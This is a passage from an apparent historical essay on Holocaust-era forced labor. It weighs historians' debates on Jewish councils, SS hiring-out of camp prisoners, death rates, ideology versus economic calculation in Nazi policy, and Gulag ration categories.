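Arendt's argument is stronger for places where people could hide. In *Secret City* (2002), Gunnar Paulsson estimated that about 28,000 Jews hid in Warsaw outside the ghetto and about 11,500 of them survived. Few people had that chance in Łódź, where the Germans had annexed the city and cut the ghetto off almost completely. Arendt later wrote that the leaders could not have resisted but could have chosen to do nothing. That criticism of Gens and Rumkowski is fairer than her claim about the number of deaths, because both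 men sent their own police to collect victims.

Isaiah Trunk's *Judenrat* (1972), a study of the councils based on Jewish records, concluded that their part in the deportations had no substantial influence on the final outcome in eastern Europe. He seems right about the fate of whole communities. But the councils affected who died first, and in Oszmiana probably how many died that day. Some of those who lived longer as a result survived the war.

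Trunk also believed that the German authorities had a "set task" of reducing the Jewish population through poverty and disease, and that corruption and traces of humanity partly frustrated it. Browning replies that officials with such a task would not have asked for better rations or boasted to their superiors of lower death rates. Michman (2024) credits Browning with the first challenge to the older view that the ghettos were a planned stage of extermination. If Browning is right, the councils had better reason to rely on German self-interest in 1941 than hindsight suggests.

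Bauer, in *Rethinking the Holocaust* (2001), rejects a single verdict on the councils because they behaved so differently. In Minsk, for example, the first council worked with the underground, and thousands of Jews escaped to the forests. *The Development of Holocaust Research* gives more weight to the councils' shared powerlessness, as none of their options would have changed their ultimate fate. But this does not excuse everything they did. Barasz could not have saved the Białystok ghetto on the night of 15 August, but he could have told people what he knew and let them decide whether to go to the trains.

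## Concentration camp labor: hiring out, rations and death rates

The Jews from Łódź who passed the selection at Auschwitz in August 1944 entered a labor system that had barely existed two years earlier. By the time they arrived, the SS held more than half a million concentration camp prisoners and was renting many of them to arms plants, builders and government agencies. It needed their labor far more than it had before the war, but it let them die at a much higher rate.

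### Bricks, granite and settlements

By 1937 Germany had run out of unemployed workers, and Albert Speer, then in charge of rebuilding Berlin, needed far more stone and brick than German industry could deliver. In April 1938 the SS founded a company, the German Earth and Stone Works, to supply him. Speer promised to buy 120 million bricks a year for ten years and paid 9.5 million marks in advance. The SS then built camps next to granite quarries at Flossenbürg and Mauthausen and a brickworks at Neuengamme, on the edge of Hamburg.

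The business went badly. Its managers bought machines that only skilled workers could run and staffed them with untrained prisoners, according to *SS, Economy, Labor*, a dissertation chapter on the background to the camps at Porta Westfalica in western Germany. The prisoners gained nothing from their new economic value; the SS lengthened their hours, and their death rate climbed after the war began. Pohl wrote in 1941 that the SS "fundamentally avoids business endeavor for the sole purpose of earning money" and accepted losses for the sake of its cultural goals. Michael Thad Allen, who quotes him in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume on forced labor, thinks Pohl was sincere.

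The most ambitious of these goals was to settle Germans in the conquered east, a task Hitler had given Himmler in October 1939. In January 1942 Pohl and Hans Kammler, an SS civil engineer, submitted a construction budget of 13 billion marks. Himmler asked for a larger one. Kammler proposed 20 to 30 billion, which Himmler crossed out and replaced with 80 to 120 billion, at least half of Germany's output that year. Kammler wanted about 160,000 prisoners for his building brigades.

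On 26 January 1942 Himmler told Richard Glücks, the inspector of the camps, to expect 100,000 Jewish men and up to 50,000 Jewish women in place of the Soviet prisoners he had been counting on. He wrote that great economic tasks lay ahead. Some historians have read the message as camouflage for sending Jews to their deaths, and others as a plan for SS arms factories. Allen argues that Himmler wanted the Jewish prisoners to build the planned German settlements in the East, since his number almost matches Kammler's estimate of the labor needed for construction.

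The match is weaker evidence than it looks. A letter from Pohl and Kammler about setting up the brigades, cited in *The Banality of Evil Reconsidered* (Allen 1997), is dated 10 February, so Kammler may have planned around the number Himmler had just announced. But Allen is probably right about the purpose. Jan Erik Schulte, a historian of the WVHA, also finds that the SS was focused mainly on its settlements that winter and had no clear policy on requests from firms and the army for prisoners.

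### How the factories got their prisoners

This changed when Speer became armaments minister in February 1942 and Sauckel took over foreign labor in March. The SS now risked losing control of its prisoners. In mid-March Pohl agreed with Speer's staff that firms could use prisoners, preferably in new plants inside the main camps. In *Building to Death*, Buggeln (2009) thinks SS leaders hoped to gain control of arms production this way. Allen denies that Himmler wanted to become an arms maker and stresses that industry and Speer's ministry approached the SS first.

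On 30 April Pohl reported to Himmler on changes in the camps. The German Historical Institute's *Oswald Pohl's Report to Heinrich Himmler* describes these as a shift from penal camps to work camps. Pohl's order made the commandants personally responsible for putting the prisoners to work. He required the work to be "exhausting in the true sense of the word" and set no limit on hours.

Few firms wanted to build inside the camps. In September Speer persuaded Hitler to send prisoners to the factories instead, and the SS began setting up subcamps near workplaces. IG Farben had already tried something similar. From the spring of 1941, about 1,000 prisoners had walked seven kilometers each day from Auschwitz to the construction site of the company's synthetic rubber plant.

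The number of subcamps grew slowly at first because Sauckel was still bringing in civilian workers, whom most employers preferred. There were about 80 subcamps at the end of 1942 and 186 a year later. By early 1944 Germany was losing the territories where Sauckel had found his workers, and camp prisoners were the last large reserve of labor. The number of subcamps reached 341 in June 1944 and at least 662 in January 1945.

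Employers usually asked for these prisoners. *SS, Economy, Labor* reports that managers had requested them in 22 of the 33 cases Spoerer examined, while the SS had forced them on only one firm, a maker of submarine batteries. In Hamburg, managers from the Blohm & Voss shipyard visited a gas mask factory in the summer of 1944 to learn from its experience using 500 foreign women behind an electric fence. According to the shipyard's report, the women produced more than the same number of Germans because they worked longer hours and missed fewer days.

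### What the fee bought

A firm paid 4 marks a day for an unskilled man or any woman, and 6 marks for a skilled man. Most of this money went to the Reich treasury. The firm also usually had to build the camp to SS security standards, while the SS provided the guards and normally the food.

Firms paid for prisoners by the day, which encouraged long shifts. An unskilled prisoner cost 4 marks a day, or 50 pfennigs an hour for an eight-hour shift but only 33 for a twelve-hour one. Even if exhaustion cut his pace by 30 percent, the firm got slightly more work from twelve hours than from eight at full pace, and its accounts did not include the damage to his health.

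When an unskilled prisoner died, *R*, the cost of replacing him, was close to zero for the employer, who therefore had little reason to buy extra food. The firm did invest in camp barracks, but it recovered that cost from the workforce as a whole, regardless of which prisoners were in it. Skilled workers were harder to replace, but they probably made up no more than a tenth of the prisoners in the arms industry in 1944.

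Sick prisoners were also easy to get rid of. The Neuengamme subcamps sent many of their dying men back to the main camp, where about 26 percent of male prisoners died in the first three months of 1945, compared with 11 percent in the subcamps. Buggeln points out that these transfers make the subcamps' death rates look too low.

The SS had more to lose from a prisoner's death because it had to find a replacement. But the police supplied most replacements at no charge, and the SS kept little of the money that prisoners earned. Each death deprived the Reich of a worker, but no single office had to pay for the loss.

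A well-known calculation of the SS's profit from each prisoner is poor evidence of how the SS kept its accounts. Eugen Kogon, a former Buchenwald prisoner, published it in *Der SS-Staat* (1946), but nobody seems to have traced it to an SS office. It starts with a daily fee of 6 marks, subtracts 70 pfennigs for food and clothing, and multiplies the rest by nine months of remaining life to reach 1,431 marks. It then adds about 200 marks for the dead prisoner's gold teeth and belongings, after the cost of cremation. The calculation is also suspicious because it applies the skilled rate to everyone and treats the fee as SS profit, although the treasury took most of it.

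### "Extermination through work"

The phrase "extermination through work" comes from a German document. On 18 September 1942 Himmler and Otto Thierack, the new justice minister, agreed that the ordinary prisons would hand over "asocial" convicts to the SS for this purpose. These included all Jews, Roma, Russians and Ukrainians in the prisons, Poles with sentences of more than three years, Czechs and Germans with sentences of more than eight, and repeat offenders whom the courts had ordered held indefinitely. By April 1943 nearly 6,000 of some 12,700 offenders in this last group were dead, according to figures in Nikolaus Wachsmann's *Annihilation through Labor* (1999). Most had been in the camps less than five months.

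Other prisoners were also dying in enormous numbers, as the monthly figures published by the Bavarian history institute Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte show.

| 1942 | Average number of prisoners | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 98,000 | 8,329 | 8.5% |
| August | 115,000 | 12,217 | 10.6% |
| September | 110,000 | 11,206 | 10.2% |
| October | 85,800 | 8,856 | 10.3% |
| November | 83,500 | 8,095 | 9.7% |
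| December | 88,000 | 8,800 | 10.0% |

If 10 percent of a group die each month, only 28 in 100 are alive after a year. The police kept making arrests, but the camps held fewer people in December than in July, while Pohl was supposed to be supplying industry with prisoners.

On 28 December Glücks wrote to the camp doctors that about 70,000 of 136,000 recent arrivals had died, and that at this rate the camps would never reach the size Himmler wanted. (His total is higher than the table suggests, so the two counts must have covered different groups or periods.) Himmler had ordered that deaths absolutely had to fall. Glücks told the doctors to check the food and working conditions, and said that the best camp doctor was the one who kept the most prisoners fit for work. Three days later Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, who was rounding up another 35,000 prisoners, sent Pohl a similar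 warning in a letter excerpted by Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte. He doubted that even more arrests would increase the number of prisoners while so many people died.

The monthly death rate fell. Pohl reported to Himmler in September 1943 that it had dropped from 10 percent in December to about 2 percent in August. At 2 percent a month, 78 prisoners in 100 would survive a year. By Pohl's count, monthly deaths rose to about 12,000 in March and then fell to about 4,700 in August, while the number of prisoners more than doubled. These figures suggest that fewer deaths also lowered the rate, although *SS, Economy, Labor* attributes the drop only to the growing number of prisoners. Pohl was reporting his own success, and he left out the people whom the SS killed on arrival without registering them.

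Some of the improvement cost the SS almost nothing, because since the autumn of 1942 it had let many prisoners receive food parcels, which shifted part of their upkeep to their families and the Red Cross. In October 1943 Pohl told the commandants to provide better food, warmer clothing and seven to eight hours of sleep, not out of sentimentality, he explained, but because Germany needed the prisoners' arms and legs. He wanted no more than 10 percent of prisoners to be unfit for work because of illness. Some commandants met this target by keeping sick prisoners out of the infirmary and working them until they died.

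Historians disagree about whether "extermination through work" describes the system as a whole. Herbert argued that racism took priority for the SS until 1945, and Hermann Kaienburg concluded from studying the main camp at Neuengamme that extermination through work had been the SS's guiding principle. Jens-Christian Wagner, who studied Mittelbau-Dora, found no such organized program, though he thought killing and working were often impossible to separate. Buggeln also wants historians to use the phrase more cautiously.

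The phrase "extermination through labor" fits the convicts whom Thierack handed over. For most other prisoners, the order of December 1942 is hard to reconcile with a plan to work everyone to death. It suggests instead that the leadership had expected to replace dead prisoners easily and found that replacements were running short. Himmler became concerned about the 70,000 deaths only when they kept him from enlarging the camps.

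### Construction, tunnels and factories

Death rates depended heavily on the kind of work prisoners did. Florian Freund found that in the subcamps of Mauthausen, about 30 percent of prisoners died where they mainly did construction, but only 5 percent where they mainly worked in production. Buggeln noted in his article on slavery that life expectancy for construction prisoners, even young ones, often fell below six months. They hauled heavy loads outdoors and needed little training, so the SS could replace an exhausted man the same day. Factory workers usually worked indoors and often became more useful with practice.

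At Mittelbau-Dora, in the Harz mountains, prisoners first had to build the factory. After British bombers hit the rocket works at Peenemünde in August 1943, Himmler persuaded Hitler to move production underground and staff it with camp prisoners. Kammler ran the project. Prisoners enlarged a network of tunnels and slept in them for months, amid dust and blasting. By the end of March 1944 about 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent away about 3,000 more who were too sick to work. Deaths fell once the prisoners had moved into barracks and were assembling rockets.

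But most of the prisoners never had such jobs. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the complex grew to as many as 40 subcamps, where most prisoners dug tunnels and built other facilities. The complex produced very few weapons besides the V-1 and V-2 missiles. Wagner describes how the SS moved weakened factory workers to the building gangs, where they did not survive long. About 20,000 of Mittelbau's 60,000 prisoners died. Allen cites the historian Michael Neufeld's finding that more people died producing the V-2 than were killed by its use.

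The labor that killed prisoners at Monowitz produced even less. IG Farben opened this camp beside its rubber plant in October 1942, which ended the prisoners' long walk from Auschwitz. Bernd Wagner, who studied the site, concluded that the prisoners did only about 15 percent of its construction work and that the company could probably have finished without them. IG Farben did not want to pay for men who could not work, so it agreed with the SS to limit the number of sick prisoners. SS doctors regularly picked out the weakest and sent them to the gas chambers at Birkenau, the killing center of the Auschwitz complex. Estimates of how many Monowitz prisoners died range from about 10,000 to more than 20,000.

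Freund's pattern does not hold everywhere. Buggeln compared two construction subcamps of Neuengamme. At Farge, near Bremen, at least 2,000 prisoners were building a gigantic bunker for assembling submarines. At Laagberg, 700 to 800 prisoners were building housing for Volkswagen workers. The incomplete surviving records list 105 deaths at Farge and 5 at Laagberg between June and December 1944, which makes the death rate at Farge about seven times as high.

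Buggeln attributes this mainly to urgency. The navy wanted the bunker finished, Admiral Karl Dönitz reported on it to Hitler in person, and the prisoners kept working twelve-hour shifts through the winter. Volkswagen had moved the production for which it needed the Laagberg housing, so the work there had become pointless. Nobody complained when it fell behind, and the winter working day was two hours shorter. Conditions at Farge were also worse in other ways. Its prisoners first lived in an underground fuel tank, while those at Laagberg had brick barracks and their own beds. Still, if Buggeln is right, the prisoners whose work mattered more to the regime were more likely to die of it. High *V* protects a worker only when *R* is also high, because overseers have a reason to drive him harder when his work is valuable and he is easy to replace.

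Across all the Neuengamme subcamps, Buggeln found no general difference in death rates between construction and production, and in the last five months of the war more prisoners died in the production camps. Christopher Dillon summarizes these results in his review of Buggeln's book, *Slave Labor in Nazi Concentration Camps* (sehepunkte, 2015). Subcamps with fewer than 100 prisoners often had almost no deaths, while the death rate rose steeply in those with more than 2,000.

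Death rates differed most sharply between men and women. In the first three months of 1945, 0.8 percent of the women in the Neuengamme subcamps died. About 1,500 Jewish women cleared rubble and did heavy construction work in Hamburg from June 1944 to March 1945, and 42 of them died. In another Hamburg subcamp, 518 of about 2,000 men doing similar work died within six weeks. Buggeln judges that the women were as badly fed and clothed as the men. He attributes the gap mainly to the much greater violence in the men's camps and to the small groups in which women looked after one another. The women were also younger, since the SS had chosen them at Auschwitz, and women generally survive starvation better than men.

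These figures do not match the SS's racial ranking, which placed Jews last. But Jewish men died at much higher rates than other men in the same subcamps, so the ranking still had some effect.

### The selection of Hungarian Jews

Until 1944 the SS kept most of its Jewish prisoners outside Germany, because Hitler wanted the country free of Jews. In April 1944 he agreed to bring in Jews from Hungary to build bombproof aircraft factories. Deportations to Auschwitz began in mid-May and lasted about eight weeks.

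When a train arrived, the SS separated the men from the women and children. An SS doctor looked at each person for a few seconds and selected some for work. Guards led the rest to the gas chambers, usually within hours. Those selected went into the camp, and the SS soon sent many of them on to subcamps in Germany. *SS, Economy, Labor* gives 108,000 people selected for work out of 458,000 deportees. The more common figure for the deportees is about 437,000, but with either total the SS selected roughly a quarter.

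The regime did not consider releasing children and old people, who could do little work, but it also killed many people who could have worked. The doctors sent mothers, including healthy women in their twenties, to the gas chambers with their small children because separating them on the platform might have caused a panic and slowed down the killing. The SS gave up tens of thousands of potential workers this way, even though Germany was then so short of labor that Hitler had reversed his own rule against having Jews on German soil.

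### What the SS managers wanted

Allen studied the WVHA officers who ran this system, a group of at most 200 men. Nearly 80 percent had some professional training, and many of these had degrees in economics, law or engineering. Allen argues that they also believed in what they were doing, and he rejects the idea that they were dull bureaucrats who would have administered anything. They dreamed of German settlements in the east and kept planning them until at least the summer of 1943.

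Schulte sees less of a single purpose in SS policy. According to Buggeln's summary of his view, the SS began to want efficient labor around 1942 and pursued it alongside terror. Wagner and Buggeln give ideology less weight in the subcamps, which the SS often set up in chaotic conditions. By 1944 most of the guards in the Hamburg subcamps were soldiers, policemen and customs officers, and construction firms assigned the daily tasks. These guards and the firms' staff could let prisoners die without sharing Himmler's vision.

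The two accounts are fairly compatible because they mostly concern different people. Allen's is more convincing on the head office and the SS's own companies, where ideology could override even cheap and obvious economies. In 1944, SS apprentices at the Gross-Rosen quarry complained that prisoners were getting leftover potatoes that the apprentices wanted. The managers at the camp replied that the extra food helped production. Kurt Wisselinck, a WVHA official who wrote at length about SS companies as a model of true socialism, collected statistics, called in his superior and demanded that the kitchen stop feeding leftovers to the prisoners.

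## Ideology and economic calculation in German decisions

Throughout the war, German officials faced choices between output and ideology, as in the quarrel over leftover potatoes at Gross-Rosen. Some historians think that racial ideology regularly overrode economic interest in this way. Others find economic reasons for the killing itself. These explanations have different implications for who would die and when, so they can be tested against what happened.

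### Racial limits on the use of labor

Ulrich Herbert holds that the regime's racial aims came first and that the need for labor could shape policy only within the limits they set. In *Labour and extermination*, Herbert (1993) calls this the primacy of *Weltanschauung*, the Nazi worldview. His overview of forced labor gives two strong examples. The regime refused to employ Jews from abroad inside Germany until early 1944, by which time it had killed most of the Jews within its reach. The SS closed its company Ostindustrie in the autumn of 1943, just as output was rising, and shot all 17,000 of its Jewish workers.

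Racial rules also reduced the output of people whom Germany had imported purely to work. Herbert reports that by the end of 1942 about one in six Soviet miners in Germany was unfit, and the others produced on average 37 percent as much as German miners. Including the unfit, Soviet miners averaged less than a third of German output. The authorities made no broad effort to improve performance until after the defeat at Stalingrad, when they introduced training and rations that depended on output. The workers then produced considerably more.

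The main difficulty for Herbert's argument is that the limits moved. In October 1941 Hitler gave up his ban on Soviet prisoners working in the Reich, and in April 1944 he gave up his ban on bringing in Jews. If a bad enough labor shortage could remove either ban, it is not obvious that the bans were limits at all.

Herbert's defenders can answer that the regime was only postponing its aims, and some of its leaders talked this way. In 1944 Hans Frank, the ruler of the General Government, said that once Germany had won, "mince-meat can be made of the Poles and Ukrainians" (quoted in Housden 1995, *Population, Economics and Genocide*). The answer is reasonable, but it makes Herbert's claim harder to test, because Germany lost the war before anyone could learn which concessions would have lasted.

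### Murder as a cure for overpopulation

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued that murder did not conflict with economic goals. Their book *Vordenker der Vernichtung* ("Architects of Annihilation", 1991) is about the young economists, geographers and agricultural planners who advised the German rulers of Poland. They believed that Poland had too many people for its land and machinery. In their view, peasant families ate almost everything they grew, which left nothing to invest in industry that could employ the surplus population. Germany did not want to supply the capital, so the planners proposed to raise it within Poland by reducing the number of people who lived off the Polish economy.

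In *An interview with Dr. Susanne Heim* (Goldberg and Morris-Reich, 1998), Heim gives the example of planners who wanted to merge two, three or even five Jewish shops into a single Polish or ethnic German one. The planners wrote only that the owners would no longer be part of the economy, not that the owners should die, though the planners could see the ghettos and the deportations for themselves. In her account, their main motive was a utopian idea of an efficient Europe, and antisemitism gave them the criterion for choosing whom to remove. According to the journal's summary, Heim and Aly argue in *The Holocaust and Population Policy* that economic considerations "primarily dictated" the murder of the Jews.

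The historian Dan Diner objected that Aly and Heim had taken the planners' documents at face value. He read the language of efficiency as a bureaucratic rationalization for existing hatred. A planner who counted a shopkeeper as surplus because he was a Jew had already made race a premise of the calculation. Diner added that the Nazis never killed anyone for economic reasons alone. Herbert (1994), in *Racism and rational calculation*, similarly treats "utilitarian" arguments as a way of legitimizing Nazi policy.

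Aly replied that from 1938 the planners tied the removal of the Jews to much wider population schemes. In October 1939, for instance, the historian Theodor Schieder was working on a memorandum about a remnant Polish state that would depend on removing the Jews and farming more intensively. Aly argued that the regime planned two genocides in sequence, first of the Jews and then of a large part of the Slavs. Hatred of Jews does not explain the second. Housden accepts that an overall scheme of this kind existed by March 1941, when Frank announced that four to five million Germans would replace the 12 million Poles in his territory within fifteen or twenty years.

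It is harder to show that the planners influenced the decision to murder. Heim's clearest example is the 1941 report on the Warsaw ghetto by Rudolf Gater's office. It listed the destruction of the ghetto's inhabitants as one option, and Frank's government discussed the report three times. But Frank responded by choosing production over starvation, as Christopher Browning stressed in a 1992 reply to Aly and Heim. The deportations to Treblinka still began a year after Frank's decision.

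Heim conceded some of this in the interview, saying that she and Aly had perhaps overemphasized economic plans because everyone else had overlooked them, and that economics could not explain why the Germans hunted for Jews on the farthest Greek island. Asked about the trains from Hungary in 1944, she suggested that German leaders feared revenge from any survivors and thought their crimes were already too great for anyone to forget. In *Europejski wymiar Zagłady w książkach niemieckich historyków*, a Polish review of German books on the Holocaust, Logemann notes that Aly's later work gives antisemitism more weight.

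One of Heim's stories supports Diner's argument better than her own. In October 1945, an economist who had advised the Germans in Poland was working for the British occupation government. He thought that Hamburg, full of refugees and short of machines, was now overpopulated too. He wrote that one could employ three-quarters of the people at a middling level and let the other quarter die, but he ruled this out because "we can't make a selection". He recommended employing half the population efficiently and having them feed the rest. In Poland, where the state had already decided whose lives did not count, he had reasoned in the same way about surplus people and recommended excluding the Jews.

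### Food and housing against labor and trains

Gerlach calls it "popular but untenable" to say that the murder of the Jews was simply anti-economic, and he considers it arbitrary to argue over whether ideology or the war economy took priority. A country fighting a major war is short of nearly everything, so its economic interests conflict. Employers wanted Jewish workers alive, and the railways had few trains to spare for deportations, but officials responsible for food and housing benefited from every person deported or killed. He adds that some actions made no sense for the national economy but benefited individuals, such as people who could move into a murdered family's apartment.

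Browning disagreed with Aly and Heim, but he wrote that Gerlach makes a strong case for an "interdependent and fluctuating" relationship between the murders and economic concerns. Logemann places Gerlach close to Aly, with whom Gerlach wrote a book on the deportation of the Hungarian Jews.

With so many interests involved, though, a historian can find an economic reason for almost any outcome. He could say that the Germans spared a group because they needed its labor, or killed it because they needed its food. Gerlach can avoid this problem only by tying particular killings to particular shortages, at dates and places that other historians can check. He makes this kind of argument when he dates the decision to starve Soviet prisoners who did not work.

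Adam Tooze ties the killing and the recruitment of labor to the same food supply. Every worker Fritz Sauckel brought to Germany had to be fed from a supply that was already too small, and the regime found the food by withholding it from people whose work it valued less. In a German review of Tooze's *Wages of Destruction*, also titled *Wages of Destruction*, Roth (2013) praises Tooze for bringing research on the Holocaust back into the history of the Nazi economy. Roth's criticisms are mostly about other matters, above all how little Tooze says about firms and workers.

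The dates are a more direct objection to Tooze. Frank told his government in December 1941 that an end had to be made of the Jews "one way or another". The regime had lowered the German meat ration in June 1941, but it did not make its first severe, general cut in civilian rations until April 1942. Food shortages in 1942 therefore cannot have produced the decision to kill the Jews of Poland. They could still have affected how fast the Germans carried it out, and this narrower claim is easier to defend.

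### Why 1942 and 1943 point in different directions

The summer of 1942 fits this version of Tooze's claim well. Berlin was demanding that the General Government deliver far more grain to the Reich. By 24 August, trains had been running to Treblinka for a month. According to Frank's official diary, his government planned that day to stop feeding about 1.2 million Jews and to keep feeding some 300,000 who worked for the Germans.

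Cutting off Jews' official rations saved little food. If the Jews of the General Government were entitled to no more than the 420 calories a day allowed in Minsk, the rations of 1.2 million of them would have fed about 250,000 people at 2,000 calories a day. But many ghetto inhabitants had survived on smuggled food, and German officials wanted that food too.

Labor shortages should have slowed the killing that summer, but they did so in only a few workshops. Between April and December, Sauckel's staff brought 1.3 million Soviet civilians to Germany. In the terms used earlier, this lowered *R*, the cost of replacing a Jewish worker in the Reich, and it also raised the demand for food. Herbert himself says that the supply of Poles and Ukrainians weighed heavily in the decision to deport the Jewish arms workers of Berlin. So the protection of Jewish workers where substitutes were scarce does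 not favor one explanation much over another. The killings after the Berlin deportation are better evidence for deciding between them. By Herbert's count, three transports that reached Auschwitz in March 1943 carried 2,757 of these "armament Jews", and the SS killed 1,689 of them immediately. There were substitutes for them in Berlin, but German industry as a whole was still short of workers.

Food shortages explain much less about German decisions in 1943. Housden traced the treatment of Poles and Jews through Frank's 38-volume diary to test Aly and Heim's argument. In December 1942 Frank's deputy Josef Bühler warned that two million Poles would soon be without official rations. Frank listed the ideas circulating in Berlin and Kraków, which included exterminating all the Poles, feeding only those who worked for Germany, and taking everyone able-bodied to the Reich. If the regime had killed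 people whenever food ran short, this shortage would have been an opportunity to kill Poles.

Hans Frank, the governor of occupied central Poland, kept back 200,000 tonnes of grain that he was expected to send to Germany, and from 1 September 1943 he set the rations of Polish workers at 80 percent of the normal German level. He argued that Germany needed the Poles as a quiet supply of labor. But in October his officials were discussing the remaining Jewish camps as a security threat. An SS officer asked for lists showing how many inmates really worked for the Reich, so that he could "deport" the others. In early November the SS shot the Jewish workers of the Lublin district, including those making army uniforms.

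Military defeat and the shortage of workers improved the position of Poles but did not protect Jews in the same territory in the same year. Housden concludes that the Nazis regarded the Jews as an immediate racial threat and the Poles as a long-term burden, and that population economics was marginal to the Holocaust.

His comparison of the Poles and the Jews is less straightforward than he suggests. Killing 12 million Poles would have caused a revolt across the army's supply lines, while the surviving Jews were few and mostly already confined. Fear of revolt alone might have made Frank more careful with the Poles, but it does not explain why he saw them as Europeans who could be useful to Germany while treating the survival of any Jews as a partial defeat. Herbert seems to explain best which group the Germans gave up when they could not feed or control everyone. Gerlach and Tooze better explain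 why so many of the victims in Poland died in the second half of 1942.

### The road through Ukraine

Poles and Jews in the General Government mostly did different jobs, which might partly explain why they were treated differently. But Andrej Angrick, in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume on forced labor, describes a building project on which several groups did much the same work for the same authorities.

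When Himmler toured the southern front in December 1941, the roads were so bad that he flew part of the way and canceled a meeting with a general. The army was preparing to advance on Stalingrad and the Caucasus, and many of its supplies would have to travel along *Durchgangsstraße IV* (transit road IV, or DG IV). The road ran from Lwów through Vinnytsia, Uman and Dnipropetrovsk to Taganrog and Rostov. The state construction agency Organisation Todt provided engineers, private German firms ran the building sites, and the SS provided workers and guards. Hitler wanted the road built as primitively as possible, with a surface that would last two or three years.

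The planners intended to use Soviet prisoners of war as laborers. In March 1942 a construction battalion reported that of the 1,052 prisoners it had taken over so far, 183 were dead and 174 sick. An Organisation Todt supervisor near Nemyriv recalled that rations fell so low between January and March that typhus and other epidemics spread through the prisoners' camps. To make the men work harder, the Germans threatened to send them back to the ordinary prisoner-of-war camps.

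The SS then conscripted almost every able-bodied civilian living within fifty kilometers of the road and paid them piece rates. When orders came to speed up the work, the Germans raised the workers' pay and gave them more tobacco, sugar and cloth. The workers slept in their own villages, grew food and bartered, and were safe from deportation by Sauckel.

The third group was Jewish. German police had already shot most of the Jews who lived near the road, but some of the survivors worked on it in 1942. By summer the SS needed more workers and turned to Transnistria, the Romanian-ruled part of Ukraine across the Bug river, where the Romanians held deported Jews in camps. On 19 August an SS section chief led about 3,000 of them back across the river, and others followed that autumn and in May 1943. Many went willingly, and one survivor remembered thinking they would be better off working for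 "a civilized people".

| Group | Housing | Food and pay | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war | Guarded camps | Starvation rations in early 1942 | 17 percent of one battalion's prisoners dead by March 1942 |
| Local civilians | Own villages | Piece rates, extra goods, own crops | Unknown number of deaths, but much better chances |
| Jews | Guarded camps | Soup, a little bread, forbidden barter | Guards shot most of those who could no longer work |

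One account gives the Jewish workers' daily ration as 215 grams of bread, 260 grams of potatoes, 70 grams of unshelled peas and 20 grams of meat, all barely edible. At ordinary food values, this is roughly 1,000 calories for people who broke stones by hand, built embankments and hacked ice.

The value of the work cannot explain these differences. Rudolf Wolters, a confidant of Albert Speer, traveled along the road in May 1942 and noted that the Jews did the best work and that some volunteered for two shifts in a row. He added, "They know what's at stake now." An employer interested only in output would have given them terms at least as good as the villagers'.

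He might still have reasoned that the Jews were easier to replace than the villagers. Villagers could run away to the partisans, and once the SS had conscripted everyone within fifty kilometers, there were no more to take. The SS could get more Jews from across the river. A low *R* would explain why the Germans starved them. But it does not explain why the SS closed whole Jewish camps when a section of road was finished, which commonly meant shooting the prisoners, although other sections still needed workers. Nor does it explain why the police had already killed the local Jews, so that the SS had to get more from the Romanians.

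Angrick's evidence does not allow a comparison of death rates, because nobody counted the dead by group and even the size of the workforce is uncertain. German prosecutors later estimated a workforce of 50,000 prisoners of war, 50,000 civilians and 10,000 Jews for 1942, and 70,000 people in all for 1943. Hans-Adolf Prützmann, the senior SS commander in Ukraine, claimed more than 140,000 workers in June 1943, a figure Angrick finds more plausible even if Prützmann was exaggerating. The groups also overlapped only partly in time. The prisoners of war were dying in the winter of 1942, when captured Soviet soldiers were starving everywhere, and most of the Jews from Transnistria came later. The information on the villagers' pay comes from Jürgen Stroop, an SS officer who had served on the road and talked about it to a fellow prisoner in Warsaw while awaiting trial.

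The conduct of the men who ran the building sites is evidence of how Germans on the spot ranked their captives. It is little help in explaining why leaders in Berlin wanted the Jews dead, because these men had not made the decision to murder the Jews of Ukraine. When the Germans retreated, they picked out the strongest of the remaining Jewish prisoners and sent them west, some to the ghetto of Bershad in Transnistria, where a few survived.

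### Firms that took workers at a loss

The private firms on DG IV and elsewhere had their own reasons for taking forced laborers. The usual explanation is that these workers were cheap and that, by the last year of the war, managers mainly wanted to save their machinery and their own positions for peacetime. Peter Hayes accepts much of this but points out that forced labor often failed to pay for itself. For example, using prisoners of war to pile stones cost more than free German labor would have.

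Hayes therefore looks for political and social motives. One is the wish to keep monopolies, which he finds at both IG Farben and Degussa, a metals and chemicals company that used forced laborers at Gleiwitz, near Auschwitz. He compares such firms to the people of Konitz, a Prussian town where in 1900 most Christians came to repeat outrageous accusations against local Jews that the Prussian authorities did not believe. A historian of the town called this "an act of allegiance to a community". In Hayes's view, German firms accepted forced labor in much the same spirit, and by the last year of the war executives had to invent ways in which it made economic sense.

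The cost comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because free German workers were mostly unavailable. A firm that refused prisoners often had to leave the work undone and risk losing the contract. A company that accepted unprofitable workers to protect a monopoly was still acting in its commercial interest. Hayes would be wrong if firms commonly refused unprofitable forced laborers and lost nothing by refusing. The Salzgitter steelworks did calculate the cost of its starving Soviet prisoners, but it kept them and disputed the fee.

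Hayes took the stone-piling example from a company history. Roth distrusts such histories when the company has paid for them, because he thinks they exaggerate the distance between firms and the regime. Roth also reports Tooze's finding that German business earned higher returns on capital between 1936 and 1943 than ever before. With such profits, a builder could lose money on every prisoner who piled stone and still profit from the state contract that required it.

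## Work categories and output-linked rations in Soviet camps

The Soviet police ministry usually both fed its prisoners and used their labor, unlike the German firms that left prisoners' food to the SS. Its officials could therefore make food depend on output. They graded each prisoner's fitness, gave him a daily work norm and set his rations by how much of the norm he met. This was standard practice in the Gulag for most of Stalin's rule, and German managers tried something similar with Soviet miners after Stalingrad.

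### From the medical inspection to the ration

A doctor or medical assistant first assigned each prisoner to a work-capacity category. *Coercion versus Motivation*, Borodkin and Ertz's study of the Arctic nickel complex at Norilsk, quotes an internal lecture from 1945 or 1946 in which V. G. Nasedkin, the head of the Gulag, explained the categories.

| Category | Physical condition | Work |
|---|---|---|
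| 1 | Healthy | Heavy |
| 2 | Minor deficiencies | Medium-heavy |
| 3 | Pronounced deficiencies and diseases | Light, or individual physical work |
| 4 | Severe deficiencies | None (disabled) |

In the mid-1920s, officials on the Solovetsky Islands sorted prisoners into three classes, for heavy work, light work and invalids, and set rations by class. Anne Applebaum reports in *Gulag* (2003) that the strongest received 800 grams of bread a day and the invalids 400. Later officials used medical grades mainly to assign work and tied rations to output.

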